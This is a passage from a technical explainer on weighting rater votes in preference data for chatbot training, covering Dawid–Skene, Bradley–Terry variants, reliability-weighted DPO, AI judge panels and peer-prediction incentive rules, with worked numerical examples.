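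A pass of EM never makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but EM can settle on a solution that is only better than nearby ones. In Hao and Duan's example, for instance, it settles on the answers of a wrong majority. Cai and Li prove that, in their system for chatbot users, EM finds the true values given enough data, provided the company knows how often attentive people prefer the stronger model.

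### How much one vote should count

Suppose Ines votes for response A, and Paul and Ruth vote for B. Before seeing the votes, the company thinks that A and B are equally likely to be better. The votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the votes went to B.

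Dividing one product by the other gives odds of 4 to 1 for A. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight that depends only on the rater's accuracy:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Ines's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and Paul and Ruth each have ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The total for A is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39 after rounding, which is ln 4. Ines could outvote at most five raters like Paul.

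Under this formula, a rater who flips a coin has zero weight, and a rater who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their votes count in reverse. Weighting votes in proportion to accuracy would change the winner to B, because Ines would have 0.9 / 2.1 = 43% of the influence.

### Learning scores and competence together

Dawid–Skene estimates each pair's label separately, so it needs several votes on the same pair. If the same items appear in many different comparisons, a method can instead give each item a Bradley–Terry score and learn about raters from how well their choices fit the scores. Crowd-BT, from 2013, works this way. It assumes that a rater chooses according to the scores with probability c and according to the reversed scores otherwise:

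P(first preferred) = c × σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − c) × σ(r₂ − r₁)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with c = 0.5 is guessing.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, put the rater's competence, β, inside the formula:

P(first preferred) = σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

A competence of 1 means the rater is good, 0 means they guess, and −1 means they systematically pick the worse item. The two formulas describe different kinds of weak rater, as the table shows.

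| Difference in score | Better item chosen, Crowd-BT with c = 0.75 | Better item chosen, Shejole's formula with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 62% | 62% |
| 4 points | 74% | 88% |

Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button, even on obvious pairs, while the newer formula suits raters who struggle with close calls but recognize large differences.

Votes alone cannot determine both the raters' competences and the scale of the scores, because only the product of the two affects the choices. A rater with competence β = 0.5 facing a gap of two points behaves exactly like a rater with β = 1 facing a gap of one point, so doubling every score and halving every competence leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also changes nothing. By convention, Shejole and colleagues therefore shift the scores to average zero, rescale them to a root-mean-square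 of one, and adjust the competences to match. A rater's competence then has meaning only relative to that of other raters on the same set of items.

This convention does not determine the direction of the ranking. Reversing the sign of every score and every competence also leaves the votes equally likely, so the same data fit both a ranking by mostly good raters and the opposite ranking by mostly hostile ones. Choosing between them requires assuming that most raters are better than chance.

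Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between raters and items. With the scores fixed, it updates each rater's competence by

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

where d is the score of the item the rater chose minus the score of the item they rejected. The factor κ, which comes from the previous pass, is 1/4 when the current β × d is zero and shrinks as it moves away from zero. A rater who chose the higher-scored item in seven of ten comparisons, each with a gap of one point, ends up with a competence of 0.85. One who chose it in three of ten gets −0.85. With the competences fixed, the algorithm finds the scores by solving a set of linear equations, in which the votes of raters with negative competence count in reverse.

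Each update provably comes close to the best possible one, but the proof relies on conditions that real data rarely meet. The number of comparisons must exceed the number of raters times the number of items. Scores must also lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect rater comparing items at opposite ends of that range would choose the better one only 55% of the time.

### Tests of BoRaEM

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces looked older, covering 9,150 photographs. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method ranked correctly.

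| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating rater competence gained only 0.2 percentage points on FaceAge, perhaps partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed test questions about faces of very different ages. BoRaEM had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 7 seconds on FaceAge compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

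The researchers then added fake raters to FaceAge, including random clickers, raters who always chose the same side of the screen, and raters who reversed their answers. When fakes made up as much as 44% of the pool, BoRaEM and two older methods with similar formulas declined least, while plain Bradley–Terry declined substantially. Estimating raters' competence is therefore most useful when a company has no other protection against spam.

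In another simulation, the researchers drew competences evenly between −1 and 1, so that about as many raters were hostile as honest. BoRaEM still recovered the ranking well. Votes like these fit the true ranking and its reverse equally well, so something other than the votes, such as the starting values, must have determined which of the two BoRaEM returned.

Neither dataset resembles chatbot rating. A photograph can appear in dozens of comparisons, but a chatbot response usually appears in only one, so its score can't be linked to the scores of responses in other comparisons. To use BoRaEM's formula in chatbot training, a company would need a reward model that predicts scores from a response's text.

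### From error tables to training weights

Many preference datasets do have several votes per pair, which suits Dawid–Skene. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use it in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Raters can choose the first response, the second or a tie, so each rater has a three-by-three error table. RGPO turns the tables into a training signal in four steps:

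1. It gives each rater a reliability score, which is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly.
2. It labels each pair with the most probable true label and drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
3. It measures how one-sided the votes are. Leaving out votes for a tie, it gives each rater a share of the influence in proportion to their reliability score and adds up the shares, p and 1 − p, on the two sides. The pair's consistency is s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
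4. It multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a weight of ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting that the researchers usually leave at 1.

Because s is never negative, the weight in the last step is always at least 0.5. When λ is 1, the weight is also at most 0.88. The table shows the weights for four equally reliable raters.

| Vote | Consistency | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
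| 2–2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An evenly split pair that remains after the second step therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The paper's appendix mentions normalizing the weights to a range of 0 to 1. If this means stretching them to fill the range, it would remove the floor, but the formula does not do this.

The pair weights also make little use of the Dawid–Skene estimates. In the earlier example, Dawid–Skene gives A a probability of 80%. RGPO's third step gives Ines only 43% of the influence, so the consistency is 0.015 and the pair gets a weight of 0.51, almost the same as an even split would get. A rater who picks among the three answers at random has a reliability score of one third, which still gives them about half the influence of an average rater in the larger of Huang and colleagues' datasets, whereas log-odds weights would give them none.

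### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues used MultiPref (10,461 pairs, 227 raters) and the part of HelpSteer2 that records individual votes (11,824 pairs). They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with DPO and two of its variants. The baseline gave every rater an equal vote. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, and the figures below correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult questions. The table gives the win rates for DPO.

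| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, equal votes | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, equal votes | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Most gains are between one and three points. The largest came with SimPO, a variant of DPO, when training Llama on HelpSteer2. The model's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 36.9% to 26.1% with RGPO, compared with 6.1% when votes were weighted equally.

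For Llama on MultiPref, most of the improvement came from the Dawid–Skene labels. Llama scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with those labels but no pair weights, and 35.8% with the pair weights but labels set by equal votes.

RGPO's improvement may have come more from discarding close calls than from estimating which raters to trust. Dawid–Skene classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with filtering by the raters' own stated confidence, which gave 36.1%, but that filter removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest votes.

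Two other details weaken the case for reliability. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated all votes in the same list position as one rater's. Each "rater" is therefore a mixture of people, yet RGPO helped about as much as it did on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval 2 result also varied from 36.1% to 39.1% depending on λ, a range as wide as the whole gain. The best result came from λ = 3, which keeps every pair's weight between 0.50 and 0.66.

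### Panels of AI judges

Companies increasingly use panels of AI models as raters, and the same methods apply to them. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula much like BoRaEM's to eight small language models' comparisons of news summaries. They then measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human scores, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Crowd-BT scored 48.4, a Bradley–Terry model that treats all judges as equally reliable scored 49.4, and the new method scored 50.5. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 50.4, so estimating reliability with the new method made the panel about as good as its best member.

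The estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with each judge's actual performance and at 0.90 with how rarely the judge contradicted itself, for example by preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The method largely rewards consistency. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently favor longer responses, no method without an answer key can distinguish them from judges who are right.

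Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel matched that majority 72.0% of the time, and its best member did so 71.8% of the time. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

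Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

A panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 has 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind would not raise this above about 2.6. A better weighting formula cannot supply the information that independent judges would have added. Across four datasets, including one of preference pairs, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the right answers.

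### How the estimates go wrong

The first requirement is overlap. Dawid–Skene needs groups of at least three raters who judge many of the same pairs, and BoRaEM needs a chain of comparisons that connects every item to every other. When overlap is thin, different starting values give different answers. Raters with few votes also get extreme scores. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found a tail of raters with reliability below 0.4, but most of them had judged very few pairs, so a company that dismissed them would be punishing them for being new.

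Raters must also be better than chance on the whole. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 60% and 60%, with every true label reversed. One hostile rater among good ones is easy to spot because they disagree with the others more than half the time, but a hostile majority can't be detected from agreement rates alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses Dawid–Skene to flag unreliable verdicts by AI judges, chooses whichever of the two solutions agrees better with the majority vote. It would be safer to choose between them using a handful of checked answers.

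The earlier calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose Paul and Ruth are still right 60% of the time, but both favor short responses and so agree on 90% of pairs instead of 52%. The calculation then puts their accuracy at 95% and Ines's at 59%. With only three raters, the company can't detect this mistake from agreement rates alone, because three agreement rates are just enough to determine three accuracies. Four raters produce six agreement rates, so the company can check whether one set of four accuracies fits all six. If two raters agree far more often than their estimated accuracies imply, they probably share a source of error.

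If the company has some right answers, it can also check whether judges are unanimous more often than they would be if their errors were independent. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with the same error rates had erred independently, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. Most published methods don't correct for correlated errors. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), another extension of Bradley–Terry, leaves them to future work. Raters can also make the problem worse deliberately, since a rater who expects to be scored on agreement with others has a reason to copy the likely majority.

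Finally, each pair must have one true label. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, ordinary preference training assumes that combining conflicting answers recovers a true signal. They argue that this assumption holds better for some tasks and raters than for others. Dawid–Skene relies heavily on it. If 100 raters with an estimated accuracy of 60% split 60 to 40, the model assigns a 99.97% probability to the majority label. If the split only reflects differences in taste, the useful label is 0.6, the share of raters who chose the majority answer.

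One MultiPref prompt asks for good ways to keep food warm. Two raters preferred one list of suggestions and two preferred the other, but RGPO still labeled one list as better. Supposed errors may be real differences in preference when the same raters dissent together on the same kind of pair, such as pairs with one long and one short response. The model then scores these raters as unreliable even though they answered honestly.

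### Updating the estimates as votes arrive

Basic EM goes through the whole dataset on every pass, but online preference learning produces new votes every round. The simplest adaptation keeps running totals, which step 2 uses to calculate each rater's table. When a batch arrives, the system estimates its labels with the current tables, adds the results to the totals, and recalculates the tables. Multiplying the old totals by a number slightly below one each round makes older votes gradually count for less.

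The early totals come from poor tables, so the company should occasionally rerun EM on the full history. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination to score the emotions in videos from people's pairwise judgments. It makes a quick provisional update after each comparison to help choose the next one, then does a full recalculation once enough comparisons have accumulated. It also reserves 20% of comparisons for linking videos with different score levels, which keeps the set connected. For a preference-learning company, though, a later recalculation cannot undo training on labels that turn out to be wrong.

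Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build the estimation into training itself. Their method can work with one vote per pair because the language model in training supplies a second opinion. If the model gives probability p to the rater's choice being the better response, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the vote is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

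This is the Dawid–Skene calculation with the model as an extra rater. For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the estimated probability w that the vote is correct is 0.9 when the model is undecided and 0.32 when the model gives the rater's choice only a 5% chance. Training then treats the vote as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w, so a w of 0.32 pushes the model mostly against the rater's choice.

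After each batch, the system moves the rater's reliability a fraction α of the way toward the average w of their votes in that batch:

new η = (1 − α) × old η + α × average w

With α at 0.1, a rater at 0.90 whose latest votes average 0.60 drops to 0.87. Unlike Hao and Duan's update, this one reduces the influence of older batches. A batch has less than half its original influence after seven more from the same rater, so someone who becomes more careful can recover quickly.

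On MultiPref, the method estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters. It raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% under DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Cao and colleagues also obtained a seven-point gain for Mistral on a dataset with no rater identities, where they treated all the votes as coming from one person. With no raters to compare, that gain must have come from giving less weight to individual votes that were improbable under the model.

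The results depended heavily on the update speed, α. In the Mistral test without rater identities, the win rate was 35.5% when α was 0.1, but 30.1% at 0.01 and 31.1% at 1. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates reach each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong votes.

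## Making honesty pay when raters are checked against each other

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that compare raters only with each other but are designed to remove the incentive to copy the majority. Under each rule, a rater gets the best expected score by being honest if the other raters are honest and everyone's beliefs have a certain structure. Several of the rules also give high scores to raters who collude. No published rule seems to both keep raters honest and guarantee vanishing regret when its scores set the raters' weights.

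### Why agreement rewards copying

In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan prove that a rater can gain weight under Dawid–Skene-type estimation by reporting what the others report. In the version they analyze, the system starts as if each rater had already given a right answers and b wrong ones. After each vote it estimates the probability that the vote was correct and adds that probability as credit:

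new weight = (a + credit) / (a + b + 1)

Suppose a is 7 and b is 3, so the system initially treats everyone as right 70% of the time. Paul and Ruth vote for the first response, but Ines thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is better. If she votes for it anyway, the system gives the first response a 93% probability of being better, and her weight becomes 0.721. If she votes for the second response, the system still gives the first a 70% probability, so her credit is 0.30 and her weight becomes 0.664.

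The general formula is

gain from copying = (1 − q)(γ₁ + γ₀ − 1) / (a + b + 1)

Here q is the rater's belief that the others are right, γ₁ is the system's estimate that they are right if the rater copies them, and γ₀ is its estimate if the rater dissents. The formula compares copying with honest voting, which Hao and Duan define as drawing a vote at random from one's belief. For Ines the gain from copying is 0.8 × 0.63 / 11, or about 0.046. With at least three raters, both estimates are above one half, so any rater who is not certain that the others are right gains by copying them. Ines could be 99% sure that the others are wrong and still gain, because the votes are never checked against an outside answer.

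The proof assumes all the other raters give the same answer, so it shows that honesty is sometimes a mistake, but not that it fails when everyone else is honest. If Ines thinks Paul and Ruth are honest and right 70% of the time, she expects each of them to share her view with probability 0.62, and she does better by voting honestly. She does better by copying the others when she expects to be in the minority. Suppose she prefers the shorter response but knows that each of the others independently has an 80% chance of picking the longer one. Voting for the longer response earns her an expected credit of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the shorter one.

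Rewarding simple agreement also discourages raters from using specialist knowledge. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a game that rewards two players for labeling a picture identically. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

### Treating a vote as a forecast

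Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the classic peer-prediction rule in 2005. The company uses a rater's vote to predict how a randomly chosen peer will vote, then scores that prediction against the peer's actual vote with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, and each rater recognizes the better response 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a rater who thinks the longer response is better should expect a peer to agree with probability 0.78. A rater who thinks the shorter one is better should expect the peer to pick the longer one with probability 0.62. If raters were rewarded simply for agreeing, this second rater would do better to lie. Under peer prediction, the company treats a vote for "longer" as a forecast that the peer will pick the longer response with probability 0.78, and a vote for "shorter" as a forecast of 0.62. The second rater expects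 0.62, so voting honestly gives them a lower expected squared loss than lying, by 0.17², or about 0.03.

The company has to know the figures of 90% and 80%, and the raters have to believe them too. This shared belief is called a common prior. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls the common prior an unrealistic assumption and the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differing priors. A rater's own impression must also help predict the peer's vote. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed because the score did not depend on the grader's own impression, so graders gained nothing by being honest.

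Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty is only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior in which no rater can do better by changing alone. Another is for every rater to always vote "longer". In the example, honest raters have an average loss of 0.19. If everyone always votes "longer", the loss is 0.05, and a rater who votes differently has a higher loss.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the company to know the prior. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score as the sum of two parts:

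information score = ln(actual share giving the rater's answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over answers of (actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share))

The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, using the geometric mean of their predictions. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the shorter response and 70% the longer, while the mean predictions were 20% and 78%. Raters who chose the shorter response score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who chose the longer one score ln(0.70/0.78) = −0.11. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. A rater who predicted that 10% would prefer the shorter response loses 0.15.

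Raters do better by answering honestly because they should treat their own view as evidence that others hold it too. If all raters share a prior, each will expect their own answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. This argument depends on a large group, though later versions work with three raters. It also depends on the common prior, but Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents' priors were often very different.

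Lehmann also notes that the truth serum has dishonest equilibria that reward raters at least as much as honesty does. Mytsyk and colleagues prove a partial limit on collusion. If a whole group agrees in advance on one answering rule that treats the possible answers symmetrically, it cannot get a higher information score than it would by being honest.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

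In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed using several tasks to correct for agreement that would have happened anyway. The simplest version of their rule gives Ines a point if she and Paul agree on a pair, and subtracts a point if her answer on that pair matches Paul's answer on a different pair. If both raters give the same fixed answer to every pair, they gain and lose a point every time, so they score zero.

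For preference data, the result depends on how the company records the answers. The table uses the earlier example, in which the longer response is better in 90% of pairs and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Paul votes honestly in every case.

| How the company records answers | Ines's expected score if honest | Ines's expected score if she always picks the longer |
|---|---|---|
| "Longer" or "shorter" | 0.68 − 0.62 = 0.06 | 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 |
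| "First" or "second", in shuffled order | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 |

When answers are recorded as "first" or "second", as is usual, picking the longer response without reading scores higher than answering honestly. The correction removes the reward for a habit only if the recorded answers reveal it. Recording the responses' lengths would solve this problem, but raters could still coordinate on other features, such as bullet points or a confident tone.

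The rule also assumes that tasks are interchangeable and their answers are independent. Comparisons that share a response violate this, because if most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C.

### Rules designed for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this dependence into an advantage. Their rule scores one rater's comparison with the help of two other raters and a third response. Suppose Ines compares A with B, Paul compares C with B, and Ruth compares C with A. Code Ines's vote as s₁ = 1 if she prefers A and −1 if she prefers B. Code Paul's vote s₂ and Ruth's vote s₃ as 1 if they prefer C and −1 if they don't. Ines's score is

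s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

If Ines prefers A to B, that is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose Paul compares C with B, and Ruth compares C with A. If all rankings of the three responses are equally likely beforehand and each rater is right 80% of the time, Paul will prefer C with probability 0.56 and Ruth will prefer it with probability 0.44. An honest vote from Ines then has an expected score of 0.24, and a lie has an expected score of −0.24.

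Honesty is a strict equilibrium under this rule, so a rater who deviates alone has a lower expected payoff. Among equilibria in which all raters use the same strategy, honesty has the highest expected payoff, tied only with the one where they all reverse their votes. If all raters vote at random or always give the same answer, their expected payoff is zero. The company doesn't need to know the prior, but the raters must share one.

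Chen and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half when the researchers replaced the answers with random ones. This shows that the scores can separate real preferences from noise, but not whether the rule makes people honest, because nobody in the dataset was responding to the rule. The researchers chose a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, to avoid large differences in taste. They warn that the rule may fail when preferences are polarized. For example, someone who wants the newest phone features might gain by misreporting when scored against two people who want stability and a low price.

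A standard chatbot comparison has only two responses, so the company would have to generate a third and collect votes on the linked pairs. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain agreement can be enough under a stronger assumption. Raters rank several responses, and each gains a point for every pair they order the same way as a peer and loses a point for every pair they order differently. If Ines ranks A, B, C and Paul ranks B, A, C, they agree on two of the three pairs and each scores 1.

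This works if nothing favors one response over another before anyone reads them, and if each rater is more likely to order two responses correctly than incorrectly. A rater who prefers A then has reason to think that an honest peer will too. The 2026 paper recommends shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so that raters can't coordinate by agreeing to rank the first one highest. If raters can't coordinate on labels such as position, no other pattern of behavior is rewarded more than honesty. But shuffling does not hide length, which breaks the first condition when raters know that longer responses usually win.

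| Rule | What it needs | Dishonest equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Classic peer prediction | Three raters, one pair, and a common prior that the company knows | Some pay more than honesty |
| Bayesian truth serum | A large group, one pair, and a common prior that the company need not know | Some pay at least as much |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Two raters and several interchangeable pairs | None pays more; reversing every answer pays the same |
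| Scoring with a third response | Three raters, three linked pairs, and a common prior | No symmetric one pays more; reversing every answer pays the same |
| Agreement on rankings | Two raters who judge the same pairs, and responses that look alike beforehand | None pays more if raters cannot coordinate by labels; reversing pays the same |

### Using the scores as weights

Most peer-prediction rules were designed for payments and assume that a rater values each extra point equally. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that honesty may not be the best strategy for a rater who doesn't. Multiplying raw weight by 1 + α × score would preserve the incentive for one round, because expected weight would rise linearly with expected score, but dropping raters who score below a cutoff would not. The 2026 ranking rule also works with cutoffs, because under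 it honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score.

Truth-serum scores also need a lower limit, because a rater who predicts 0% for an answer that someone gives would score negative infinity. The company would have to restrict predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

Weight share creates a more serious problem. Under peer scoring, a rater's vote affects their peers' pay, which the rater usually doesn't care about, and their peers' weights, which the rater does care about. Suppose three raters have equal weights, and the system scores Ines against Paul, Paul against Ruth, and Ruth against Ines. Ines expects an honest vote to match Paul's with probability 0.55 and Ruth's with probability 0.90. If she lies, her own chance of a match falls only to 0.45, but Ruth's falls to 0.10. Under the repaired update of Freeman and colleagues, with a step size of 0.099 and one point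 of loss for a mismatch, lying raises Ines's expected share by about 0.7 percentage points. Lying brought no such gain under the same update in the earlier example with a known answer, because Ines could not affect anyone else's loss.

One remedy is to divide the raters into two pools, each with a fixed half of the total influence. The system would score the raters in each pool against those in the other, and raters would compete for weight only within their own pool. Ines could then no longer gain by damaging a competitor's score.

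### Whether a regret guarantee survives

Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, prove a regret bound for a system that never sees a true answer. It combines the raters' reports into a reference answer, such as a majority vote, and assumes that this is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half. Each rater's loss for a report p is

squared loss against the reference answer + 2η × p(1 − p)

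Errors in the reference answer pull the rater's best report toward 50%, and the second term cancels this pull. The rater then does best by reporting their true belief, provided they think the errors are independent of everything else.

With these losses, a standard weight update makes average regret against the hidden true answers shrink toward zero. The main part of the regret bound is divided by 1 − 2η, so it grows without limit as the reference answer approaches a coin flip. The bound is also loose: for example, at 95% confidence, with five raters and η at 0.2, it falls below 0.25, the loss from labeling every pair 0.5, only after more than 50,000 rounds of one pair each.

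If the company doesn't know η, Liu and Helmbold suggest splitting the raters into two groups and estimating it from how often each group's majority says "1" and how often both do. This fails when preference pairs are shuffled, because the first response is better half the time, so each majority says "1" half the time whatever its error rate. That leaves one agreement rate and two unknown error rates. Three groups would solve this, by the same calculation that recovered Ines's accuracy from three agreement rates. Alternatively, the company could check a random sample of the reference answers.

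Liu and Helmbold do not model raters who try to raise their own weight. Their bound holds only if the reference answer is better than chance, and colluding raters can make it worse than chance. Freeman and colleagues, and Hao and Duan, do model strategic raters, but their guarantees require the true answer to become known. Combining the two kinds of guarantee would require proving that raters keep the reference answer informative even though they could gain weight by coordinating.

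### Experiments with people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for eliciting honest answers without verification and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work. The clearest test of peer prediction itself is a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played a repeated game. Each player saw a private signal with two possible values and reported one of those values. The researchers showed players what every combination of reports would pay. Players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and a control group on fixed pay was more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honesty took no effort. Rating long responses takes more effort, so fixed pay might do worse there. But dynamic weighting also runs for many rounds, so raters have time to learn what gets rewarded.

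In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers have told participants that honest answers would earn the most but have not explained the scoring rule. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". In two of these studies, participants said what they would donate to a good cause, and the researchers compared their answers with what people did when the donations were real.

| Study | Real donations | Hypothetical answers | Hypothetical answers with the truth-serum message |
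|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010), share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The message clearly changed behavior, but it might have done so without a scoring rule. In a 2017 study, Frank and colleagues paid people extra for reporting heads or high dice rolls. Telling participants about an algorithm that detected truthfulness reduced exaggeration, and showing them their scores added little. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments omitted the message and showed participants only their scores, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. This is some evidence that the rule itself affects behavior.

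A company that told raters they would earn the most by being honest might not keep that promise. Honesty earns the most only if the other raters are honest and the assumptions about beliefs hold, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants did not maximize their rewards. Raters who discovered this might stop trusting the company's instructions.

A simpler rule did better in a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants received fixed pay, some were scored against outcomes, and some were scored against the median forecast of a separate expert team. Scoring against the experts made forecasts significantly more accurate than fixed pay did, and about as accurate as scoring against outcomes did. Participants had good reason to expect the experts to be close to the truth, which is much less safe to assume of an ordinary group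 of raters.

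## When raters are scored by a reward model they trained

A company without an answer key can also score its raters against a reward model, which is quick and cheap. But if the company trained that model on the same raters' answers, the system runs in a loop:

1. Raters judge a batch of pairs, and the system merges their answers into labels using the current weights.
2. The company trains a reward model on those labels.
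3. The system calculates each rater's squared loss, using the reward model's verdicts as the reference answers.
4. Raters with high losses lose weight, and the new weights determine how the system merges the next batch.

Cao and colleagues' method works much like this, using the language model being trained as the reward model. No step checks the ratings against an outside answer, so a group that starts with more weight can gain influence every round without being more accurate.

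### How a small majority grows

Suppose raters with 60% of the initial weight always prefer response A, and the rest always prefer B. The system uses Hao and Duan's update with a step size, α, of 0.1. If the reward model's verdict is whatever the weighted majority prefers, the majority has no loss and the minority has a loss of 1 in every round. The minority's raw weight therefore falls by 10% per round:

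minority's share after n rounds = 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

The verdict could instead be the weighted average of the votes, which equals the majority's share of the total weight, s. The majority's loss is then (1 − s)² and the minority's is s², so they differ by 2s − 1. At the start, s is 0.6 and the losses are 0.16 and 0.36, so the majority still gains weight, but more slowly.

| Rounds completed | Minority's share, majority verdict | Minority's share, average verdict |
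|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 19% | 34% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 3.3% |

With average verdicts and equal weights, both groups have a loss of 0.25, so the weights stay equal. This balance is unstable, because the difference 2s − 1 favors whichever group is ahead. At first, any lead over an even split grows by about 5% per round. A group that starts with 51% of the weight reaches 60% after about 46 rounds, and then its lead grows as in the table. If the other group had started with 51%, the model would have drifted toward B instead. The outcome can therefore depend on which raters the company happened to hire.

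The drift is slower if the groups agree on most pairs. The next table uses majority verdicts and gives the minority's share when the groups disagree on only some of the pairs in each batch.

| Pairs on which the groups disagree | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 29% | 19% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| 10% | 38% | 35% | 29% |

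Cutting disagreement to a tenth slows the process about tenfold but does not stop it. Real raters rarely form two fixed camps, which should also slow it. However, because each rater has a single weight, a minority that loses disputes about length also loses influence over labels for code.

### Rising agreement without rising accuracy

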